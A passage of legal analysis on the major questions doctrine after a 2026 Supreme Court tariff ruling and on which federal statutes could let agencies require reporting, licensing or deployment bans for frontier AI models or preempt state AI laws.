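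Kagan has the stronger argument here. As Levin points out in The Regulatory Review, judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another when the contexts differ. But Gorsuch is right that the methods overlap, since Kagan and Roberts used many of the same facts. The two methods would lead to different results only where the text favours the agency, as Kagan thought it did in the power plant case.

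Gorsuch disagreed with Barrett, arguing that common sense does not explain the Court's decisions. Nicotine is a drug by any ordinary understanding of the statutory definition, and closing coal plants reduces emissions, but the agencies lost both cases. He also challenged her babysitter example. Rollercoasters and hotels are fun, he wrote, so only a norm about people who exercise someone else's authority rules out the trip. If one parent gave the same instruction to the other, the trip might well be fine. He thought her account seemed to "toggle between a clear-statement rule and nothing at all".

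Barrett called this a straw man, because she had never claimed that common sense alone explains the cases. She accepts that a norm about agents can be part of the context, and that the old corporate cases support such a convention. But she denies that the Supreme Court has adopted a rule that overrides a statute's natural meaning. She also doubts that judges should create one, asking "who are we to get in the way?" if the Constitution allows Congress to grant a power.

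Amar and Mazzone answer that Barrett's question assumes the point in dispute, because a very broad grant might be unconstitutional and a narrow reading lets the court avoid deciding whether it is. That is a fair reply for grants close to the constitutional limit, but it does less to justify a clear-statement rule for large powers that are constitutional, such as a power to approve drugs or license reactors. Barrett suggested that she and Gorsuch might differ only over how much clarity to require. As she understands him, Congress must always speak precisely when it delegates any major power, whereas she would accept less obvious clues.

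Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, shows that a justice can treat the doctrine as weighing against the government's claim of power and still find general words clear enough. He agreed that the tariffs were major. To decide whether Congress had clearly authorized them, he considered whether the President was claiming a new power under an old statute, how earlier administrations had read the words, whether the subject suited the President's expertise, and whether the language was cryptic.

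He thought that all four favoured the President, mostly because of events in the 1970s. President Nixon put a 10% tariff on most imports in 1971, and the government defended it in court under an earlier law that also used the words "regulate" and "importation". An appeals court upheld the tariff in 1975. In 1976 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed import fees under a statute that let the President "adjust the imports" of a product. Congress used the "regulate … importation" wording again in IEEPA in 1977. Roberts replied that one appeals court decision had not settled the meaning of the phrase, and that the statute in the 1976 case had broader language and explicitly mentioned duties.

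Kavanaugh accused Roberts of imposing a "magic-words test". He cited the hospital vaccine case, *Biden v. Missouri*, which the government won even though the statute did not mention vaccines. Gorsuch accepted Kavanaugh's four considerations but thought only one of them, expertise, favored the President. Kavanaugh also argued, in the alternative, that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

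### Testing the accounts on an invented clause

A hypothetical 2005 statute on trade in computer hardware contains this clause: "The Secretary of Commerce may regulate the distribution of advanced computing products." The Secretary now relies on the clause to require a licence before anyone releases a frontier model.

The Secretary would face some of the same difficulties on every account. The clause covers distribution, so it could hardly support a licence to train a model. A developer would also argue that "products" means chips and computers. Even if the court accepted that a model is a product and that selling access to it over the internet is distribution, the parties would still dispute whether a power to "regulate" distribution includes a power to require licences.

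The tariff ruling supports arguments on both sides. A licence controls a transaction, so licensing is much closer than taxing to the ordinary meaning of "regulate", and Kagan accepted that the word would cover import quotas. But IEEPA expressly lets the President act by means of "licenses", and the invented clause has no such wording.

Kagan's approach gives the Secretary the best chance. A licence is a condition on distribution, and nothing in the clause excludes it. Kagan would still look at the rest of the statute and at how Congress usually delegates. Congress normally creates licensing systems expressly, as it did for drugs and nuclear reactors, so even she might hesitate to find one in a law about hardware.

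The Secretary would lose on Gorsuch's account. A power to refuse licences is a power to keep frontier models off the market, and "regulate" is the kind of general word he thinks insufficient. He could cite an 1857 Alabama case that he discusses in his concurrence. The town of Cahaba's charter expressly let it license the sale of liquor, and the town charged $1,000 for a licence. The court held that a price that high amounted to a ban, which the charter did not expressly authorize. Since an express power to license did not include a power to prohibit, a general power to regulate probably doesn't either.

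Barrett would need more context. In a hardware statute that nobody has applied to software in twenty years, the clause resembles the parent's instruction with no tickets on the counter, and the Secretary would probably lose. Kavanaugh's four considerations also weigh against the Secretary, because this would be a new power under an old statute. His argument about foreign affairs would probably not help the Secretary, since the rule would apply to domestic releases.

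Congress could instead put the same clause in a new AI safety law. Other sections of that law tell the Secretary to write safety tests for frontier models, fund a staff of examiners, and set penalties for releasing a model that fails. The law still does not use the word "licence" or anything equivalent. Barrett would probably find the other sections sufficient, since they make it natural to read "regulate" as including a check before release. Kavanaugh might agree, because the Secretary would be using the main provision of a recent law for its obvious purpose. Gorsuch could reply that Congress had authorized tests and penalties, and that requiring permission in advance is a different and larger power.

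| Account | Clause in a 2005 hardware law | Same clause in a new AI safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch: clear-statement rule | No licensing | Probably no licensing |
| Barrett: reading in context | Probably no licensing | Probably licensing |
| Kagan: ordinary interpretation | Uncertain | Licensing |
| Kavanaugh: four considerations | Probably no licensing | Uncertain, perhaps licensing |

If Congress wrote instead that nobody may release a frontier model without the Secretary's approval, the authorization should be clear enough under all four accounts.

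Of the other two measures, a reporting duty above a compute threshold would be easier to justify under the original clause than a deployment ban. If the reporting duty is not major, the court would look only for the best reading of the clause, and a power to regulate distribution could plausibly include asking distributors how their products performed. For the ban, a developer would argue that IEEPA lists "prohibit" separately from "regulate", so Congress would have written "prohibit" in the clause if it had meant to authorize one.

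### Counting the votes

Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, four of the nine justices who decided the tariff case, have described the doctrine as more than ordinary interpretation. Roberts is probably a fifth, although he avoids choosing. He bases the doctrine on both the separation of powers and "a practical understanding of legislative intent", a formula that Amar and Mazzone compare to a big tent. Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson and Barrett say that ordinary methods of interpretation are enough. But Barrett voted against the agencies in the power plant and student loan cases, while the liberal justices then on the Court dissented.

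Gorsuch's demand for specific language has much less support. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito share his view that the doctrine comes from the Constitution, yet they thought "regulate" clearly authorized the largest tariffs in decades. Barrett rejects his rule outright. Roberts came close to adopting it in the tariff case, but he had earlier voted to allow the hospital vaccine rule.

An agency needs five votes. For licensing under the 2005 hardware law, it could hope for Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, but the other two votes are hard to identify. Under the new AI safety law, Barrett could be a fourth vote, and for the fifth the agency would need either Roberts or Kavanaugh, both of whom sided with the liberal justices in the hospital case. This count may be optimistic, because Barrett dissented in that case.

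These predictions assume that the justices vote for the reasons they state. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court’s Rejection of Trump’s Tariffs*, raises the possibility that other factors drive their votes. He suspects that Kagan ruled against the government because of features peculiar to tariffs, and he doubts that she will become less favourable to agencies in more routine cases. He also thinks that the conservative justices who split over tariffs could reunite. A domestic licensing rule for AI would be a likely occasion for that, since it would not raise the foreign affairs argument that divided them.

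### Whether the ruling strengthened the doctrine

Some commentators think the doctrine came out of the tariff case stronger. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court throws out Trump tariffs and upholds Constitution* cites the columnist David French, who thought the case might prove the most important Supreme Court case of the century, and gives its strengthening of the doctrine as the reason. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Decision Does Little to Check Trump’s Unilateral Actions* (2026) interprets the decision to mean that Presidents of both parties will need unusually clear authority for unusually significant actions, but expects them to keep trying to make policy alone. Trump imposed new 10% tariffs under a different statute almost immediately.

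The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) identifies new arguments for companies that sue the government. Roberts applied the doctrine to the President personally, refused to exempt emergency statutes, and gave weight to the fact that nobody had used IEEPA this way before. Challengers will quote those passages, but only three justices supported that part of the opinion, so lower courts may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them.

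Levin reaches the opposite conclusion in The Regulatory Review, writing that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". He observes that Kagan reached the same result as Roberts for essentially the same reasons without using the doctrine, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided any point differently without it. Levin also thinks Barrett has retreated. He argues that if her version is just ordinary interpretation, her support for the doctrine is nominal at best. He does not expect the Court to abandon the doctrine openly, but he thinks it may matter less than it once seemed to.

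Levin's first point describes this case well, but he goes too far in adding that Gorsuch, too, gave no sign that he would have voted differently without the doctrine. Gorsuch wrote that tariffs fit the ordinary meaning of "regulate", and he listed this case among those that common sense cannot explain. His vote may well have depended on the clear-statement rule. Even without his vote, the tariffs would have been struck down as long as Roberts and Barrett accepted the textual argument they joined with the three liberal justices.

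The claim about Barrett is also debatable. She described the doctrine as ordinary interpretation in 2023, in the opinion with the babysitter example, yet she joined every part of Roberts's opinion in the tariff case, including the passage that requires the President to point to clear authorization. Kavanaugh dissented but called himself a strong proponent of the doctrine. That leaves six justices who endorse some version of it for domestic regulation, the same number as in *West Virginia*.

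The case did weaken confidence about what the doctrine requires. *What Makes a Question “Major”?* (Lim 2026) treats the justices' readings of the doctrine as inconsistent. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo 2026) considers the doctrine more contested and more fragile than the result suggests, and finds Barrett's approach much harder than Gorsuch's to apply in advance. A developer deciding whether to challenge a licensing rule would have to guess which justice's approach a lower court will follow.

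## What existing statutes let agencies do to AI developers

Four statutes come up often in arguments about federal power over AI developers: the Defense Production Act of 1950, the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934. Congress wrote all four long before anyone trained a frontier model, so an agency relying on one would face much the same objections that the President faced in the tariff case. A fifth statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), is newer, and the Commerce Department used it in June 2026 against two Anthropic models.

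### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War so that the President could direct industry toward military needs. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The important parts for AI are Section 705, which lets the President collect information from companies, and Title I, which lets the President allocate supplies and put defense orders ahead of other orders.

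Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Congress later clarified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department has long used the section to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime.

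President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who owned the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of the reporting in January 2024.

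In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Each quarter, companies would have told the Department about any such training they planned for the next six months, and then answered its questions. The Department estimated that at most 15 companies would be affected. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation withdrew the instruction to collect reports but did not change Section 705, so a later President could reissue it. No court ruled on whether the reporting duty was lawful.

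The government would have a good chance of defending it. Section 705 expressly mentions reports, and the military has an obvious interest in knowing which companies can build models that find software vulnerabilities and whether a foreign government could steal those models.

Developers would reply that the earlier surveys were usually one-time questions about an industry's capacity, while the 2024 rule demanded continuing reports about a product's safety. That looks more like supervision than research. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) describes Biden's use of the section as controversial. The reports must also help the President administer the Act, and it is hard to see how tests of a chatbot's behavior with teenagers would do that. A reporting duty limited to security and dangerous capabilities would be much safer legally.

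Any licensing power would have to come from Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. A data center is a facility and computing time is a service, so the President could claim the power to allocate them only to training runs that the Commerce Department has approved. The Act's definition of national defense would help him because it covers homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have stretched the definition to subsidize industries they favor.

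But allocating something usually means deciding who gets it when there isn't enough, and a licence would apply even if computing power were plentiful. Title I also bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. In 1950 the Act expressly let the President requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. A court would be reluctant to find an equally intrusive power in the word "allocate". The history of subsidizing products, which Grabow criticizes, is also weak evidence of a power to forbid them.

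A deployment ban fits the Act even less well, since Title I is mainly a means of making companies supply things. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains a February 2026 dispute in which the Pentagon raised the Act in an ultimatum to Anthropic, whose chief executive had ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. An order to serve the military is nearly the opposite of an order to withdraw a product. The government might try to combine the two by reserving all of a model's capacity for defense, leaving none for the public. That would be an allocation in the ordinary sense, but it would probably fail unless the military actually wanted the capacity.

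### Why information is easier to demand than permission

Courts have given agencies wide latitude to demand information since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had told salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set a lenient test, under which the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the request must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Court explained that an agency does not need evidence of wrongdoing and may ask "just because it wants assurance" that companies are obeying the law.

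An agency can ask questions just because it wants assurance, but it has no comparable freedom to require a licence. Congress has given many agencies broad powers to ask questions, whereas it has usually created licensing systems one industry at a time, with standards for granting a licence and a way to appeal. A judge who reads a general statute as letting an agency collect reports is therefore finding a power that Congress often includes in such statutes.

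The harm from a mistaken ruling also differs between reporting and licensing. If a court wrongly upholds a reporting duty, developers waste staff time and reveal some secrets to officials, who must keep most of them confidential under Section 705. If it wrongly upholds licensing, a useful model may never be released, and nobody will know what it would have done. Developers reasonably fear that officials will use the reports to pressure them over releases. If the government began punishing developers for the content of their answers, its defense of a reporting duty would weaken.

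### The Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Under a test Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits of the practice do not outweigh that injury.

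The FTC already applies Section 5 to AI products. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that filed a joint comment on the FTC's AI policy, lists cases about what companies told customers about a chatbot that was supposed to replace a lawyer, AI systems for recognizing faces and spotting weapons, and the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

A frontier developer could face the same kind of case if it publicly promised to withhold any model that failed certain safety tests and then released one that failed. The FTC could call the promise deceptive if it mattered to customers. But EFF points out that the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it. The developer could probably keep selling the model as long as it told the truth.

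An unfairness case might let the FTC go further. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete models it had trained on users' pictures. These terms come close to a deployment ban on a single company. Both cases were settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed the terms on a company that refused.

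The FTC would also need to prove likely injury. It might succeed if thousands of criminals were already using a model for fraud, but it would have more trouble with a model that could one day help somebody make a weapon, because the harm is less certain and the benefits to other users are large. A vaguely worded order could also be thrown out. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt reasonable data security, because the order did not identify any specific act that the laboratory had to stop. An order to make a model "safe" would have the same defect.

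Licensing would require a general rule, and the FTC's power to make rules is limited. Section 18 of the FTC Act, enacted in 1975, lets the agency "define with specificity" practices that are unfair or deceptive, but it must show that the practice is prevalent and offer hearings, among other steps. In 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television advertising of sugary food to children. *The Washington Post* mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny", as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls, and Congress later tightened the procedure. The procedure is still an obstacle. In 2025 an appeals court struck down a rule meant to make subscriptions easier to cancel because the FTC had skipped an analysis required for rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year.

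The FTC has sometimes relied instead on Section 6(g), a short provision that lets it "make rules and regulations" to carry out the Act. In 1973 an appeals court allowed it to use this provision to make filling stations post the octane rating of their petrol. In April 2024 the FTC used it again to ban nearly all non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining or starting a rival business. The ban, which would have affected about 30 million workers, also relied on a separate part of Section 5 about unfair methods of competition.

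Three federal judges disagreed about whether the FTC could issue its rule banning non-compete agreements. One in Pennsylvania thought it probably could. One in Florida agreed that the agency could make substantive rules about competition, but thought this rule probably failed the major questions doctrine. One in Texas held that Section 6(g) of the FTC Act authorizes only housekeeping rules, such as those governing the agency's own procedures, and set the rule aside nationwide in August 2024. The FTC abandoned its appeals in September 2025.

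The Texas ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned competition, not deception. It still makes Section 6(g) a weak legal basis for an AI rule, and the Florida ruling suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine even if it accepted that basis. Under Section 18, the FTC would have to argue that releasing a frontier model without its permission is itself an unfair practice. It could cite cases in which it treated careless data security as unfair, but in those cases it told companies to take precautions and did not claim that they needed its approval to operate.

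Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special" reports about their business. In September 2025 the agency used it to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test chatbots that act as companions. In 1978 an appeals court upheld a much larger program that required hundreds of manufacturers to report every year. The FTC could send similar orders to developers that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model, such as 10²⁶ operations. The questions would have to concern matters within the FTC's authority, such as consumer harm or competition, and the agency would need approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more developers.

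### IEEPA after the tariff ruling

The tariff ruling held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but it left the statute's other powers in place. In a declared emergency, the President may still "investigate", "regulate" or "prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. All three AI measures would control transactions, so the majority's objection to the tariffs would not apply to them.

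The main difficulty is that IEEPA requires a foreign interest. If an American company releases a model to American customers, the government could point to the company's foreign shareholders, or to foreigners who use the same model. Sanctions officials have long read "any interest" broadly, but this theory would let the President require a license for almost any product of any large American company. A court would probably consider that a major power that IEEPA does not clearly grant.

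Measures aimed at foreign dealings have a much better chance, and the government has already used compute thresholds in them. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and required notice of some investments involving systems above 10²³. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who train large models. Both relied on IEEPA, as did Commerce's June 2024 order banning US sales of antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Commerce could issue a similar order against a Chinese AI model.

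Such an order would run into an exemption in IEEPA. The President cannot use the statute to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, such as films, photographs and news wire feeds. In 2020, two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok under IEEPA. They reasoned that the app carried informational materials between countries and that banning it would indirectly regulate them.

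A chatbot produces text, images and code, so its foreign developer could make nearly the same argument. The government might respond that the Treasury's sanctions rules deny the exemption to material that does not fully exist when the transaction takes place, and that a chatbot writes its answer only after a user asks for it. But that response depends on the Treasury's reading of the statute, which a court can reject after *Loper Bright*.

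It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model's weights. A file of weights is literally information, and some developers publish theirs. But people normally use the file to run a program and can learn almost nothing by reading it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which would support the government by analogy. They cite an encryption case in which an appeals court distinguished code that communicates with people from code that only instructs a machine. The exemption has its own wording, though, and "regardless of format" is hard to reconcile with a rule that people must be able to read the file.

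### Whether the Communications Act covers AI

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone companies, broadcasters and cable operators under the Communications Act. Many of its strongest powers concern telecommunications, such as telephone calls. Congress defined telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A chatbot does not fit that definition because it generates a reply to the user's question.

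An online AI model fits much better into another of the Act's categories, the information service, which offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming" information via telecommunications. This classification gives the FCC little authority, because Congress imposed few duties on information services.

The FCC lost authority over internet access in January 2025, when the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that broadband companies offer an information service rather than a telecommunications service. The ruling struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which had required those companies to treat internet traffic equally. The judges cited *Loper Bright* as their reason for deciding the matter themselves. If the company that carries a chatbot's answers doesn't provide a telecommunications service, the company that generates them probably doesn't either.

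The FCC has some power over the use of AI on telephone networks. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent to use them. The FCC could defend that ruling with the ordinary meaning of "artificial". But its power over calls does not extend to the training or release of the model that produced the voice.

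The FCC could also claim ancillary authority, an implied power to take the steps needed to carry out its express duties. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), an appeals court rejected the FCC's use of this power against Comcast for interfering with its broadband customers' file-sharing, because the FCC had not tied its order to any duty in the statute. An AI licence would be even further from the FCC's statutory duties.

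FCC chairman Brendan Carr has said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Act covers AI. Bullock finds that almost all specialists think it does not. One of them, Lawrence Spiwak, wants the federal government to override state AI laws but calls the attempt to do so through this Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility". All three measures would probably fail.

### Using agencies to displace state AI laws

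Officials who want less regulation of AI need authority from Congress as much as officials who want more. Those who want less have focused mostly on the states, which have legislated much more on AI than Congress has. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) counts at least 149 key AI laws in 40 states since 2019. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directs several parts of the federal government to act against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome.

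Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it. A federal regulation can do the same, but only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. EFF cites a 1986 Supreme Court decision for the principle that an agency without such authority "literally has no power to act", and so cannot preempt anything. The executive order does not change this, and Bullock notes that it does not claim to preempt any state law by itself.

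#### The FCC's disclosure standard

Trump directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The likely targets are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices.

The FCC would first have to show that it can regulate AI developers. It lost on a similar point in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), after it repealed net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from passing their own. To justify the repeal, it had classified broadband as an information service, which put broadband outside its main regulatory powers. The appeals court upheld the repeal but not the preemption, holding that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

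A deregulatory FCC could displace SB 53 only by establishing that the Communications Act covers frontier models, and a later FCC could then use the same authority to impose much heavier duties. The major questions doctrine would also be an obstacle, because the agency would be using a 1934 statute to claim a new power over a large industry and intrude on state law.

The FCC appears to have made little progress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026) describes the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement.

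#### The FTC's policy statement

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. In the statement, the FTC argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts an AI system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological goals. The FTC also argues that a state law requiring such deception would conflict with Section 5 and that federal law would preempt it to that extent, giving Colorado's AI Act as an example. Comments closed on July 31, and Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal four months later.

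The general concern has support outside the agency. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a think tank comment, argues that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical information. The legal logic is also sound, within limits. If a state actually ordered companies to lie to their customers, they could not obey both the state and Section 5.

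EFF mainly objects that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires AI systems to produce false output. Colorado's original 2024 law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Bullock thinks it was a bad law, but notes that it covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require any false output. An inaccurate answer is not necessarily deceptive if the company has explained how its system works. Bullock also knows of no case in which the FTC has used the ban on deception to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

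A policy statement has little legal force. The law firm BCLP calls it the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue. Courts may find the FTC's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. EFF compares the statement to the internet principles that the FCC adopted in 2005 and later tried to enforce against Comcast. It quotes the court's response that such statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

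EFF adds that the FTC's position fails the major questions doctrine. That argument is stronger against a future rule than against the statement. The FTC can say that it is only describing a conflict Congress created when it banned deception, and that judges will decide whether the conflict exists. But if the agency tried to set a national AI accuracy standard and used it to displace state laws, it would be claiming a large new power from general statutory language. EFF argues that Section 18's more formal procedure would not save such a rule, and it is probably right, because following the correct procedure does not expand the power Congress delegated.

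#### Lawsuits and grants

The Justice Department can sue states without any delegated power to regulate AI, but it needs a federal law or constitutional provision that the state has violated. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to bring these suits. One of its legal theories relies on the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or placing clearly excessive burdens on it.

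Bullock thinks this theory is unlikely to succeed against the best-known AI laws, because they treat companies from every state alike and the Supreme Court took a narrow view of the doctrine in a 2023 case about pork. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that technology companies can now adapt their products to each state, which courts once thought impossible online. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot's features than for its training, because a developer can hardly train a separate frontier model for every state. A state rule about training would therefore affect the product everywhere.

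The courts have not settled any of this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the suit (Ko and Stroud, *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, 2026). On May 14, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and mostly requires documentation and notices to consumers. The FTC's criticism of Colorado came seven weeks after the signing.

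xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on software that creates fake nude images of real people. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban on September 4, 2026, and xAI appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company relied on the First Amendment and lost the motion mainly because it had waited too long to sue. The ruling has no bearing on whether an agency can preempt state law.

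The order may have its greatest practical effect through broadband funding. Trump directed the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. The grants come from a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access, and Bullock reports an estimate that more than $21 billion will fall into the category that could be withheld.

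States would argue that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and never made the funding depend on their AI laws. They could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to government benefits in the student loan case. Using a broadband program to change AI policy is new, far from the program's purpose and an intrusion on state lawmaking. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute protects many of the Commerce Department's decisions from review unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct, so the states might struggle to get a court to consider their arguments.

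A state that expects to win may still not want to wait years for its money. Ko and Stroud describe a Utah bill on AI safety and transparency that passed a committee unanimously, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. They also describe an Arizona proposal on labelling synthetic media, which they had helped develop, that stalled after the December order. Neither example proves that the threat to funding was the cause, since most bills fail anyway. Ko and Stroud write only that the changed policy environment may have been at least part of the reason in Arizona. If such pressure works, it does so without a court deciding whether the administration had the authority.

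### Likely outcomes under each statute

These predictions assume that an agency acts under the statutes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Statute | Measure | Likely outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reporting above a compute threshold | Upheld if the reports serve national defense |
| Defense Production Act | Licensing or a deployment ban | Struck down |
| FTC Act | Reporting above a compute threshold | Upheld if the questions concern consumers or competition |
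| FTC Act | Licensing | Struck down |
| FTC Act | Deployment ban on one model | Possible with proof of serious consumer injury |
| FTC Act | Preempting state AI laws | Fails unless a state law requires deception |
| IEEPA | Reporting of foreign customers or investments | Upheld |
| IEEPA | Licensing or banning domestic releases of US models | Struck down |
| IEEPA | Deployment ban on a foreign model | Uncertain because of the exemption for informational materials |
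| Communications Act | Any of the three measures | Struck down |
| Communications Act | Preempting state AI laws | Struck down |

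## Whether national security claims relax the requirement

The government has a plausible argument that courts should not require clear authorization from Congress for an AI measure. Some justices think the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security measures. The government would probably defend a licensing rule or a deployment ban as such a measure, because frontier models can find flaws in the software that hospitals and armies rely on, and officials worry that foreign spies could steal a model or that someone could use one to make a biological weapon.

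### Kavanaugh's exception

Justice Kavanaugh set out the idea in a concurrence in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where the Supreme Court rejected a nondelegation challenge involving telephone and internet subsidies. He wrote that courts presume Congress keeps major decisions for itself "in the domestic sphere". He thought this presumption was wrong about what Congress intends in national security and foreign policy, where it usually means to give the President room to respond to changing threats and writes any limits it wants into the statute. Kavanaugh added that the President has some constitutional powers in these fields that he can use without a statute. No other justice joined the concurrence.

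Justice Kavanaugh developed the argument in the tariff case, in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined. The Court has based the major questions doctrine on the separation of powers and on a practical understanding of what Congress intends, and Kavanaugh argued that neither supports applying it to foreign affairs. The separation-of-powers reason comes from the rule against delegating legislative power, which the Court has long applied loosely to foreign affairs. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), for example, it upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to two South American countries at war. As for intent, Congress has written foreign affairs statutes in general words since the founding. A 1794 law, for example, let the President lay embargoes whenever he thought public safety required it.

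Kavanaugh also wrote that the Court had never applied the doctrine, "or anything resembling it", to a foreign affairs statute. That is a little too strong, because the Court did something similar in the passport case *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), although it based that decision on the freedom to travel.

### The reply from Roberts and Gorsuch

Chief Justice Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, in a part of his tariff opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. The government had argued that Congress writes such statutes broadly so that Presidents can deal with the unforeseen, and Roberts replied that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the student loan case. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including one from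 the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

Roberts's position on emergencies has more support than the three votes it received in the tariff case. The student loan opinion had six votes, including those of Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, and in his tariff dissent Kavanaugh argued for an exception for foreign affairs, not for emergencies in general. Declaring an emergency over AI would probably not be enough to exempt a President from the doctrine.

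Roberts accepted that the President has independent powers in foreign affairs and that Congress may want to give him flexibility there. But he wrote that the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone and that Congress would not give it away in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". He did not decide how the doctrine applies to those other powers.

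Gorsuch proposed a narrower exception, under which the doctrine does not apply when the President uses only his own constitutional powers. It may also have less force when those powers overlap with Congress's, as they do over the armed forces. Otherwise it applies, even if the President has a foreign policy purpose. Kavanaugh objected that nobody has settled what "inherent" or "independent" presidential power means, so the test would produce chaos. Gorsuch answered that "foreign affairs" is no easier to define. Climate change could cause mass migration and state failure, and COVID-19 was a global pandemic, yet the Court had applied the doctrine to measures against both.

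Three justices backed a general exception for foreign affairs, and three applied the doctrine to a statute about foreign threats. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not take a side because they saw no need for the doctrine. In a footnote to his dissent, Kavanaugh added them to his own three and concluded that six justices would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs cases. He called the question at least open.

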